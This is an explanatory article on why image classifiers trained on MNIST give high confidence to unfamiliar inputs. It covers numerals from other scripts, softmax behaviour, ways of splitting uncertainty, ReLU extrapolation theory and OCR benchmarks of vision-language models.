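# How unfamiliar inputs and small perturbations make image classifiers confidently wrong

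## What does it mean for an image classifier to be uncertain?

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of an image and outputs one class from a fixed list, along with a number that people read as its confidence. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the rules by which it decides. The algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the labels people have given to a large collection of example images. The standard small collection for research is MNIST, which has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. MNIST is easy to classify, and the modest network that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained for *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* got 1.69% of the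 test digits wrong.

Suppose a classifier of this sort receives three images. The first is a clean 7. The second is the same 7 with grey marks scattered over its black background, too faint to stop a person from reading the digit. The third is ٦, the Arabic-Indic numeral six, which is shaped much like a 7 but belongs to a script absent from MNIST. The classifier returns a digit and a confidence for each image. The training data give good grounds for its answer on the clean 7 and much weaker grounds for the other two answers, but all three outputs have the same form.

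The ٦ is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. The marked 7 is also out-of-distribution if collecting and scanning handwritten digits would hardly ever leave such marks. Marks chosen to make the classifier err are called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers usually limit such changes with a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With a budget of 0.1, a black background pixel can brighten to 0.1, a very dark grey, and a white pixel in the stroke can dim to 0.9. All 784 pixels can change by up to that much at once.

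### From pixels to a confidence score

The network starts from 784 brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a simple curve to the sums and passes the results on. The last layer puts out ten scores, one per digit, which can be of any size and either sign. Softmax then turns the scores $z_0, \dots, z_9$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

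The ten probabilities are positive and sum to one. The largest of them is the classifier's confidence.

Because the softmax formula uses exponentials, fairly small leads in score produce probabilities near 1. If one class leads each of the nine others by 3 points, its probability is 0.69. A lead of 5 points gives 0.94, and 7 points gives 0.99. Hendrycks and Gimpel give this as a reason softmax so often produces high confidence.

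Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 100 to all ten changes nothing. If a network gave every digit a very low score when the image resembled none of them, that useful information would be lost, because the probabilities would be the same as for ten high scores with the same gaps. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that ordinary training leaves this overall level undetermined anyway, since the training objective doesn't depend on it.

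A digit classifier must divide a total probability of one among the ten digits, even when the image contains none of them. It could assign 0.1 to each digit, but in practice the outputs are far from even. Google PAIR's *From Confidently Incorrect Models to Humble Ensembles*, an interactive explainer from 2023, gives the example of an MNIST classifier that labels a shoe a "2" with 100% confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed their digit network several kinds of image that contained no MNIST digit. Its average confidence was 86% on handwritten characters from Omniglot (a collection drawn from many alphabets), 92% on typeface characters, 87% on greyscale photographs and 91% on random Gaussian noise. On the real digits that it misclassified, the average was also 86%.

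So 86% confidence cannot be read as an 86% chance that the answer is right. Confidence can still be useful for ranking inputs, because correctly read digits tend to get even higher confidence. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a detection score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same network reached 0.96 on the Omniglot characters when low confidence was used as the sign of unfamiliarity. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" for this task, and their detection score remained a hard baseline to beat.

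### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

A confidence score does not distinguish between different reasons for doubt. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the standard distinction by comparing whether a coin will land heads or tails with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person who knows no Swahili may be at fifty-fifty on both. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, which means that it comes from chance or ambiguity in the data and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic because it comes from missing knowledge, which more or better data, such as a dictionary, could supply.

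Handwritten digits can produce both kinds of uncertainty. Some strokes sit halfway between a 1 and a 7, and even a classifier trained on every digit ever written should be uncertain about them. The ٦ is clearly a six to anyone who reads the script. The marked 7 is also unambiguous to a human reader, so if the classifier gets it wrong, ambiguity in the label doesn't explain the error.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace epistemic uncertainty to two gaps. The first, approximation uncertainty, arises because the network that training produced may differ from the best network of its type. This gap shrinks as data accumulate. The second, model uncertainty, arises because the best network of that type may differ from the ideal predictor. They think model uncertainty nearly vanishes for large neural networks, because such networks can represent almost any function. That flexibility also means that many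 different functions fit the same training images, so approximation uncertainty tends to be high, especially where data are sparse.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the data contain one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. Similarly, a film of the pen might show whether an unclear stroke was a 1 or a 7, removing the "irreducible" ambiguity. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore call the split "a modeling convention rather than a property intrinsic to the data".

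A single list of probabilities cannot distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, even in principle. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and nothing is known about another, so that every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads is one half for both, because the second coin's possible biases average to one half. Similarly, a classifier's output of (0.5, 0.5) for "1 or 7" could reflect either an ambiguous digit or the classifier's ignorance. Telling them apart requires knowing how certain the probabilities themselves are.

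### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The common remedy is an ensemble of several networks trained separately, usually on the same images but from different random starting weights. Google PAIR explains that training generally doesn't constrain what a network does away from the training data, so networks that agree on ordinary digits may give confident but different answers elsewhere. A Bayesian neural network works on a related principle, averaging over many weight settings and counting each according to how well it fits the data and a prior.

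To put numbers on the disagreement, researchers use entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. Ten equally likely digits give 3.32 bits. For an ensemble of $M$ members with predictions $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average prediction $\bar p$, an exact identity holds:

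$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\big(p^{(m)}\big) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \bar p\big)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the members, the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) explain the motivation in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Once we fix one member as the right one, there is no doubt about which predictor to believe, so any spread left in its prediction must be ambiguity. The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which measures epistemic uncertainty. It is the average distance of each member from the group, measured by $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log_2 (p_c/q_c)$, and is zero when all members agree.

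Two members and two classes are enough to see how it behaves.

| Member A | Member B | Total (bits) | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Disagreement (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When the two members put 0.99 on opposite classes, their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each member alone has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits come from disagreement. When both members predict (0.5, 0.5), the average and its entropy are the same, but the members agree, so the whole bit counts as ambiguity. A user who saw only the averaged prediction could not tell these two cases apart. When both members put 0.99 on the same class, the total entropy is only 0.08 bits.

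Researchers accept the identity but disagree about the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for its terms. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, discuss two candidate predictors that are completely certain of opposite answers. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between predictors, it is at its maximum here. If it means how many candidate predictors remain, it is close to its minimum, because learning has already reduced infinitely many candidates to two. A third definition depends on how much training data lay near the input, which the example doesn't specify.

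Wimmer and colleagues consider a two-class problem in which every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible for one of the classes, a standard way to represent knowing nothing. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, but mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits, the average entropy, are counted as ambiguity in the data, which is odd when the learner knows nothing about the data. The average entropy is only the learner's current estimate of the true ambiguity, and a learner that knows little will estimate it badly. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) makes a similar objection to the epistemic term, which is meant to measure how much unlimited further data would reduce uncertainty. Mutual information only estimates that reduction, sometimes very inaccurately. Whether the split is useful on real images is a separate, empirical question.

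### Being ignorant and reporting ignorance

The bottom row of the table raises a worse problem than labelling. Suppose the two classes are "7" and "6", the image is the ٦, and both networks give 0.99 to "7" because of its shape. Both are wrong because neither was trained on that script, yet total uncertainty is 0.08 bits and disagreement is zero. The networks' ignorance depends on their training data and the question put to them, but the reported uncertainty is calculated from their outputs. It therefore registers ignorance only if ignorance makes the networks spread their probability across the classes or disagree.

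*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) contains an equation that shows what goes missing. Pick a reference prediction $\mathring q$ and measure how far the members are from it on average. The distance splits in two:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^{(m)} \,\|\, \mathring q\big) = \text{mutual information} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar p \,\|\, \mathring q\big)$$

The last term is the "systematic gap", the distance from the ensemble's average to the reference. If the reference is a confident correct answer, (0.01, 0.99), the two members that are sure of the same wrong class have a mutual information of 0 and a systematic gap of about 6.5 bits. The two members that contradict each other have a mutual information of 0.92 bits and a gap of about 2.3 bits. Disagreement therefore reveals part of the error in the second ensemble but none of it in the first. The gap can't be used to warn of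 errors, because computing it requires the reference, which in this example is the right answer.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) builds a problem small enough to solve exactly. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All training examples are at input 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at input 1 equals a hidden bit that has no influence on anything at input 0, so a learner with a billion training examples can predict it no better than a learner with none. The uncertainty about that label is one full bit, and all of it is epistemic, because anyone who knew the hidden bit would know the label. A single example from input 1 would remove the uncertainty.

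Young then trained eight-member ensembles of small networks on a noisy version, in which the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit nine times in ten. The true epistemic uncertainty there is 0.53 bits throughout training. The ensemble's disagreement fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end, because every member moved towards predicting fifty-fifty, which minimises the training loss. The result looks like the middle row of the table, but the apparent "ambiguity" is mostly ignorance.

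That result does not carry over directly to a digit classifier. It depends on a kind of training that rehearses the question at input 1 over many simulated problems, each with its own hidden bit, and MNIST training rehearses nothing of the sort. For the more ordinary case, networks that fit one dataset exactly, Young analyses a linear model with more inputs than training examples. The members then do disagree about unfamiliar inputs. The variance of their predictions at an input $x$ is

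$$\alpha^2 \,\lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that no combination of training inputs covers, and $\alpha$ is the size of the random starting weights. So the disagreement points in the right direction, growing with the uncovered part, but its size depends on a setting that somebody chose for the sake of training. A Bayesian calculation would put the spread of the prior in place of $\alpha$. The ensemble gets the amount right only where the two happen to coincide.

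There is also evidence that disagreement shrinks in larger networks. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Fellaji and Pennerath in which measured epistemic uncertainty became small as models grew, even with limited training data. The larger networks still lacked information, but their measured uncertainty no longer reflected this.

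### Is unfamiliarity a third kind of uncertainty?

In their 2018 paper Malinin and Gales argue that two kinds are too few. They keep data uncertainty (aleatoric) and model uncertainty, which is doubt about the right weights given the training set. To these they add distributional uncertainty, which arises when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. An ambiguous digit is for them a "known-unknown": the network has the knowledge to place the image between two classes. A foreign numeral is an "unknown-unknown". Their formula gives each kind its own factor:

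$$P(c \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(c \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

Here $D$ is the training set, $\theta$ stands for the weights, and $\mu$ is a list of class probabilities such as softmax produces. The middle factor is new and lets a single network, called a Prior Network, output a distribution over such lists. For a clean 7, the distribution should concentrate on the list that gives "7" probability 1. For a stroke that could be a 1 or a 7, it should concentrate on the list that gives each probability one half. For the ٦, it should spread over all possible lists to express that any probabilities might be right.

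In a test on artificial data with three overlapping clusters of points, the entropy of a Prior Network's averaged prediction was high both where the clusters overlapped and far away from them, so it did not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A measure of the spread over lists of class probabilities did, because it was low across the whole training region and high outside it. However, a Prior Network learns to spread out by training on examples of unfamiliar input, which somebody has to supply. The experiment shows that one network's output can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, but it is much weaker evidence that a network would do so for kinds of unfamiliar input missing from those examples.

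The older view, which is still common, treats uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as a form of epistemic uncertainty. Malinin and Gales note that the Bayesian framework counts a mismatch between training and test data as part of model uncertainty, on the reasoning that plausible weight settings disagree about unfamiliar inputs. A 2026 tutorial by the medical-imaging group CREATIS-MYRIAD lists distributional uncertainty among the sources of epistemic uncertainty. In their next paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales treat "epistemic" and "distributional" uncertainty as synonyms for "knowledge uncertainty".

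Much of this is a difference in vocabulary, but there is also a real disagreement about what "reducible by more data" means. The ٦ is clearly a case of epistemic uncertainty if the term covers any missing knowledge that more or better data could supply. If the term covers only what more data from the same source would remove, it excludes both the ٦ and Young's hidden bit. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more samples from the same source and a part that shrinks only with data from elsewhere. This keeps the practical advice that Malinin and Gales wanted from their third kind, which is to collect data from the unfamiliar distribution, while still recognizing that the problem is a lack of knowledge.

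It also explains why the definition of an out-of-distribution input says "rarely or never". In Young's construction, the uncertainty eventually falls if even a tiny share of the training examples comes from the missing region, but a smaller share means more training examples are needed. If one example in a million came from that region, a training set the size of MNIST's would most likely contain none.

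## What does a digit classifier do with numerals from another writing system?

Kannada, an Indian language with nearly 60 million speakers, has its own ten digits, which people in the state of Karnataka still use every day, including on licence plates. For the dataset in *Kannada-MNIST* (Prabhu, 2019), 65 volunteers in Bangalore each filled a sheet by writing every digit 128 times. Software then cut out each digit and centred it in an image of the same format as MNIST.

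To check that the images had come out right, Prabhu ran three of the ten Kannada digits through a network trained only on MNIST, which had 99.4% accuracy on the MNIST test set. The Kannada zero has the same shape as the Western zero, and the Kannada three and seven both look much like a Western 2. On one volunteer's sheet, the network labelled 95% of the zeros "0", 96% of the threes "2" and 83% of the sevens "2". Prabhu considered these good results because they showed that the scans resembled MNIST digits, but the network had misidentified nearly all the threes and most of the sevens.

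Other people's handwriting gave similar results. For the 47 volunteers whose digits went into the Kannada training set, the three figures were 94%, 96% and 96%. They were lower, at 83%, 87% and 74%, for the eight volunteers in the test set, whom Prabhu had picked because their digits matched the expected MNIST labels least well.

Prabhu chose these digits for their resemblance to MNIST digits, so the results don't show what the network does with the other seven. For example, he reports no MNIST label for the six, which many volunteers wrote like a mirrored 3. The figures also ignore confidence, so a three labeled "2" with a probability of 0.4 counts the same as one labeled "2" with a probability of 0.9999.

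### Confidence on letters and other scripts

The nearest evidence on confidence comes from handwritten letters. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) reports on an ordinary MNIST network with a test error of 0.51%. Its average confidence was 0.99 on MNIST digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters and 0.65 on small greyscale pictures of clothing. Using confidence to tell letters from digits gave an AUROC of 0.88. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted 37% of the letters and 12% of the clothing pictures.

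Several groups have also tested MNIST networks on a set of Japanese characters in the same image format. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) describes these as handwritten hiragana, which stand for syllables rather than numbers. The table shows average confidence, with the AUROC in brackets. The figures for ordinary networks come from *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* (2020) and *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024), and those for a Bayesian neural network come from *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig, 2020).

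| Source of the network | MNIST digits | Latin letters | Japanese characters | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hein and colleagues | 0.991 | 0.821 (0.883) | not tested | 0.654 (0.972) |
| *Learnable Uncertainty under Laplace Approximations* | 0.998 | 0.846 (0.895) | 0.713 (0.989) | 0.767 (0.988) |
| *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* | not given | 0.959 (0.634) | 0.837 (0.938) | 0.850 (0.907) |
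| Hobbhahn and colleagues (Bayesian) | 0.942 | not given | 0.513 (0.974) | 0.397 (0.992) |

Results vary a lot between networks trained on the same digits. For letters, the AUROC ranges from 0.63, not far above guessing, to 0.90, so no single figure describes how confident MNIST networks are on unfamiliar writing.

The order of confidence across image types is more stable. All three ordinary networks were most confident on Latin letters, and the two that also saw Japanese characters were slightly less confident on those than on clothing. So it doesn't seem to matter much whether an image contains writing. Confidence on letters is probably high because some share their shapes with digits. A handwritten o, l, z or s can pass for 0, 1, 2 or 5. Another result from Hein and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a second network to spread its probabilities evenly over the ten digits whenever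 it received noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence. Average confidence fell from 0.65 to 0.24 on clothing, but only from 0.82 to 0.75 on letters.

The Bayesian network was much less confident on Japanese characters than the two ordinary networks, but it was also less confident on real digits. Its lower confidence did not make it clearly better at telling the characters from digits, since its AUROC of 0.974 lies between those of the ordinary networks.

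### Strange shapes, shared digits and false friends

These averages mix images that pose different problems. A numeral from another script can have a shape unlike any digit the classifier was trained on, which I call a strange shape.

A numeral from another writing system can look like a familiar digit. The Kannada zero also has the same value as the digit it resembles, which makes it a shared digit. The Kannada three and seven resemble digits with different values, so they can be called false friends, the language teachers' term for words that look familiar but mean something else.

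False friends also occur in scripts other than Kannada. *1,729 vs. १७२९* (Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) shows the digits of 21 scripts side by side. The Bengali four looks like an 8, the Bengali seven looks like a 9, and the Arabic-Indic six, ٦, looks like a 7. Shared digits are also common, since most of the 21 scripts write zero as a circle or oval.

In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) ran a cleaner test of strange shapes than the averages above provide. They took Omniglot characters from 50 alphabets, removed those that a person would take for a digit, and shrank the remaining 31,460 to MNIST size. They then mixed these with MNIST digits and ran them all through a network trained on MNIST. The network gave 5,644 images a confidence of exactly 1, and 343 of these were Omniglot characters.

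Softmax can't produce exactly 1 in theory, but single-precision arithmetic rounds the result to 1 when the top score leads the runner-up by about 17 points. Because these 343 characters had the highest possible confidence, no threshold could reject them and still accept any digits. Even the strictest threshold left an error rate of 6.1%. However, only about 1% of the Omniglot characters reached a confidence of 1, compared with roughly half of the digits. Confidence therefore helps detect unfamiliar shapes, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also found, but it fails completely for some of them.

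A better score could in principle flag those 343 characters, because their pixels differ from those of any digit. Digits that the two writing systems share don't need to be flagged. A detector that rejected every Kannada zero as foreign would be right about the image's origin, but it would discard correct answers.

### Why the image alone cannot expose a false friend

Suppose a Kannada writer's three and an English writer's 2 are identical, pixel for pixel. Any score computed from the image alone is then the same for both, so no threshold can flag the classifier's wrong answer of "2" for the Kannada numeral without also flagging its correct answer for the English one.

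If Kannada threes as a group were indistinguishable from MNIST twos, any score for telling them apart would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whether it was softmax confidence, the disagreement of an ensemble or the distance to the nearest training image.

A numeral from another writing system that looks like an MNIST digit is, strictly speaking, in-distribution, because the process behind MNIST often produces similar marks. The rule that connects marks to numbers has changed, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would be right not to flag the image.

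The best objection to the argument is that real Kannada threes don't match MNIST twos perfectly. Prabhu found visible differences in slant and width between the two datasets as a whole. A network trained on Kannada digits can also tell most threes from sevens, although the MNIST network calls nearly all of both "2". The images therefore contain details a detector might use. But a detector that responds to Kannada handwriting style would also flag Kannada zeros, which the MNIST network gets right, and it would still miss any three that looks just like an ordinary 2.

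Bayes' rule shows what could settle the matter. For a mark $x$ that is either a Kannada three or a Western two,

$$\frac{P(\text{three} \mid x)}{P(\text{two} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{Kannada three})}{p(x \mid \text{Western two})} \times \frac{P(\text{Kannada three})}{P(\text{Western two})}$$

The first ratio on the right compares how well the mark fits each reading. If it fits both equally well, that ratio is 1, and the answer depends entirely on how common each numeral is where the image came from. Suppose one in ten such marks in a pile of forms is a Kannada three and the rest are 2s. The best answer is then "2" with a probability of 0.9, and it will be wrong one time in ten. In a pile of forms from a Kannada-speaking office, the best answer to the same image may well be "3".

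For a network trained only on MNIST, uncertainty about a Kannada three that looks like a Western 2 is epistemic in the broad sense that also covers the ٦. If the network is then trained on equal numbers of Kannada threes and Western twos that look alike, it should learn to give each reading a probability of one half. It would then flag every mark of that shape as uncertain, including the Western twos. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric as long as the network sees only the single image.

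Kannada lettering next to the number, a neighbouring digit whose shape exists only in Kannada, or knowing that the photograph shows a licence plate from Karnataka can reduce the ambiguity. Arithmetic can help too. If the unclear mark plus 4 makes 7 on a bill, the mark is a three.

Scholars of ancient scripts work this way. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018) recounts how Charles P. Bowditch deciphered Mayan numbers carved as the heads of gods. From experience with Mayan calendars, Bowditch first read one head on a tablet from Palenque as a 9. He ruled that reading out when the results calculated from it did not fit the dates on the tablets, which he could not have done by looking more closely at the head alone.

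### Do large vision-language models still fail?

Unlike an MNIST network, large vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text, are trained on many scripts and can use the rest of a page as context. They can also answer "I can't read this," whereas an MNIST network always outputs a digit.

The larger models do well on typed numerals. Reddy and colleagues asked four of them to convert numbers from 20 scripts into Western digits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 92% right on average, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro 89%, and Llama 3.3 70B 77%. All four were perfect on Kannada. Most of the low scores were on rare scripts such as Osmanya, used for Somali, where Claude got 7% right and Llama 13%, although Gemini got 97%. Arithmetic was much harder, and average accuracy fell by between about 66% and 87% when the same sums used other scripts. Telling the models the script's name made no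 noticeable difference, while giving them a table that matched each digit to its Western equivalent helped most.

Typed text avoids the problem of false friends, numerals that look alike but stand for different numbers. A computer stores the Kannada three and the Western 2 as different codes, however similar they look on the screen, whereas a model classifying an image has only the shape.

Results on images of unusual numerals are far worse. In *KhatianDoc*, Hasan, Ratul and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the signs that Bangladeshi land records use for shares of a plot. The main unit is the ana, one sixteenth of a plot, which has its own written marks. No model correctly transcribed more than one of the 95 images, most of which were cut from real handwritten records. Each family of models tended to substitute its own set of wrong symbols. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, answered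 with the Bengali rupee mark 11 times.

Hasan and colleagues also gave the models the signs as text, along with the rule for converting them into decimals. Every model that returned numbers had an average error of 0.40 to 0.42, worse than the 0.24 that would have come from always guessing the average value, about 0.39. However, all six models were small or mid-sized, and the test allowed only very short answers and did not prompt the models to reason step by step. Stronger models allowed to work through the rule might do much better.

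*GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on images of running text, rather than numerals, in 158 scripts. A transcription counted as correct if at most 5% of its characters were wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 95% of the Latin samples right, but no model got more than 7.7% right on average across the 148 scripts least common online.

The models' behaviour resembled that of the MNIST network. Averaged over models and scripts, 68% of the outputs were in the wrong script, often a better-known relative of the right one, such as Greek for Coptic or Arabic for Syriac. Only 6% were blank. The prompt asked for a transcription without commentary, so the models had little opportunity to express doubt. Still, one model, dots.ocr, returned nothing 42% of the time, which shows that a model can abstain under the same instructions.

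Kargaran and colleagues also tested whether context helps by giving GPT-4.1 the language, the script and the exact set of characters in each image. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 percentage points on average and didn't change for 125 of 149 scripts. Context can help a model choose between two readings of characters it has learned, but it is of little use if the model has never learned to recognise the characters.

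Newer models still read some languages much better than others. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) tested 17 models on text in 32 languages and found that many, especially those outside the leading group, did much worse on less common scripts and languages. GPT-5.5 was among the less consistent models and had particular trouble with Arabic. Claude Opus 4.8 also had severe drops, including some on Chinese and English, which scarce training data can hardly explain. The test had 640 samples, about 20 per language, so the results for any one language are rough. It also didn't measure how the models handle unfamiliar numerals. The direct evidence on images of numerals comes from the smaller models in the land-record test.

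## Why can confidence be high where there was no training data?

A false friend misleads a classifier by looking like a digit, but resemblance doesn't explain why 343 Omniglot characters received a confidence of exactly 1. Wang and colleagues had already removed the characters that a person would take for digits. Part of the explanation is that a standard network computes a function with a definite value for every input, even where no training image constrained that value.

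### A function made of straight pieces

In many image networks, the hidden units (those in any layer before the last) use ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, as the curve they apply to their sums. If a unit's sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

Once it is settled which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The score for class $k$ is then a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant:

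$$f_k(x) = \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ holds one weight per pixel, $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ is the weighted sum, and $a_k$ is the offset. The weights and offset stay the same until the image changes enough to switch some unit on or off. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into flat-sided regions, and the network is linear apart from the offset inside each one. A fully connected network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ on-off patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Hein and colleagues point out that convolutions, skip connections, and average and max pooling preserve this piecewise linear structure.

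Training data influence where one piece ends and the next begins. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted the curve $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with small ReLU networks of twelve hidden units. Going from 5 training points to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places. Beyond the last training point, no data constrain where the network bends, so the last piece continues in a straight line. If its slope at 3 is about 6, the network's output at 6 will be about 27, but the true value is 36.

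### What happens far from the data

Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues applies this to classifiers. Multiplying every pixel of an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves the input along a straight line away from the all-black image. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so an input that leaves a region along this line can't return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the input must eventually reach one that it never leaves.

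From then on, the lead of class $k$ over class $l$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_l(\alpha x) = \alpha \,\langle v_k - v_l,\, x \rangle + (a_k - a_l)$$

The offsets stay fixed while the first term grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The logit of the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x \rangle$ eventually exceeds all the others by a growing margin, so its softmax probability tends to 1.

The theorem's one condition is that no two classes share the same weights $v_k$ in any region. If the two leading classes shared weights, the gap between their scores would stop growing. This would happen in a region where every unit in the last hidden layer was off, because the scores would then consist only of offsets. Hein and colleagues consider such sharing hardly imaginable in a normally trained network, though they don't prove that training avoids it. The theorem also covers only "almost any" input, since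 an image could lie exactly on the boundary where two classes tie.

Confidence rises quickly as an input is scaled up. Suppose that there are two classes, the input is already in its final region, the offsets are zero and one class leads by 1.5 points. That class's probability is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 0.82. Scaling the input by 3 makes the lead 4.5 points and the confidence 0.989. Making the input five times as bright has the same effect as five times the evidence would, raising the lead to 7.5 points and the confidence to 0.9994.

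Far enough from the training data, the predicted class depends only on the input's direction from the origin. Moving the input further in that direction makes the classifier more confident in the same class, even though the input is also moving further from the training data.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to inputs in which only one part grows. The fixed part acts as an extra offset in the first layer, so the same argument applies. The paper's classifier grades the severity of Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan and a date. An ordinary ReLU version becomes overconfident as the date moves away from the training years, even if the scan looks unremarkable.

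Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfident classifiers, can't prevent this. It divides all the scores by one fixed number, the temperature, before softmax. With a temperature of 3, the input scaled by 3 has a confidence of 0.82 again, but scaling it by 15 brings the confidence back to 0.9994. Rejecting low-confidence inputs fails too, because inputs like these get high confidence.

Hein and colleagues conclude that techniques operating on the classifier's output cannot identify such inputs. This conclusion is too strong if "output" includes the raw scores. A top score of 5,000 would be a clear warning if no training image had scored above 30. That warning is missing from the softmax confidence, which depends only on the gaps between scores.

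### A classifier that does lose confidence

High confidence far from the data is not inevitable for classifiers in general. In a radial-basis network, each training image $x_l$ contributes to the score of class $k$ an amount that fades with distance:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \beta_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2}$$

The coefficients $\beta_{kl}$ come from training, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the contributions fade with distance. Far from every training image, all the scores are close to zero, so softmax gives every class about the same probability.

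Theorem 3.2 puts a distance on "far". Let $K$ be the number of classes, $r$ the distance to the nearest training image, and $A$ the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes. Every probability is within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ if

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}\right)$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training image is 2.6 units away. Making the coefficients a hundred times larger increases that distance only to 3.4, because $A$ appears inside a logarithm. The theorem does not give this guarantee for unfamiliar images that are closer to the training data. Hein and colleagues present it as proof that classifiers can have low confidence far from the training data, and they call finding neural networks with a similar guarantee a very important open problem.

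### Pixels have a maximum brightness

Brightening a digital image can't raise a pixel above 1, the value for white, so the theorem's far-away region contains no valid images. Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but they tested how far out an input has to go before confidence becomes high.

They started from random noise, with every pixel value drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and looked for the smallest factor they could multiply it by to raise a network's confidence to 99.9%. They then clipped the scaled noise back to the valid range, so every value above 1 became 1. They did this for networks trained on MNIST, photographed house numbers (SVHN), and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or a hundred (CIFAR-100).

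| Training images | Median factor needed for 99.9% confidence | Inputs still above 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

For the MNIST network, multiplying the brightness by 1.5 was enough. Training on noise images raised the factor for three of the four networks but did not remove the effect.

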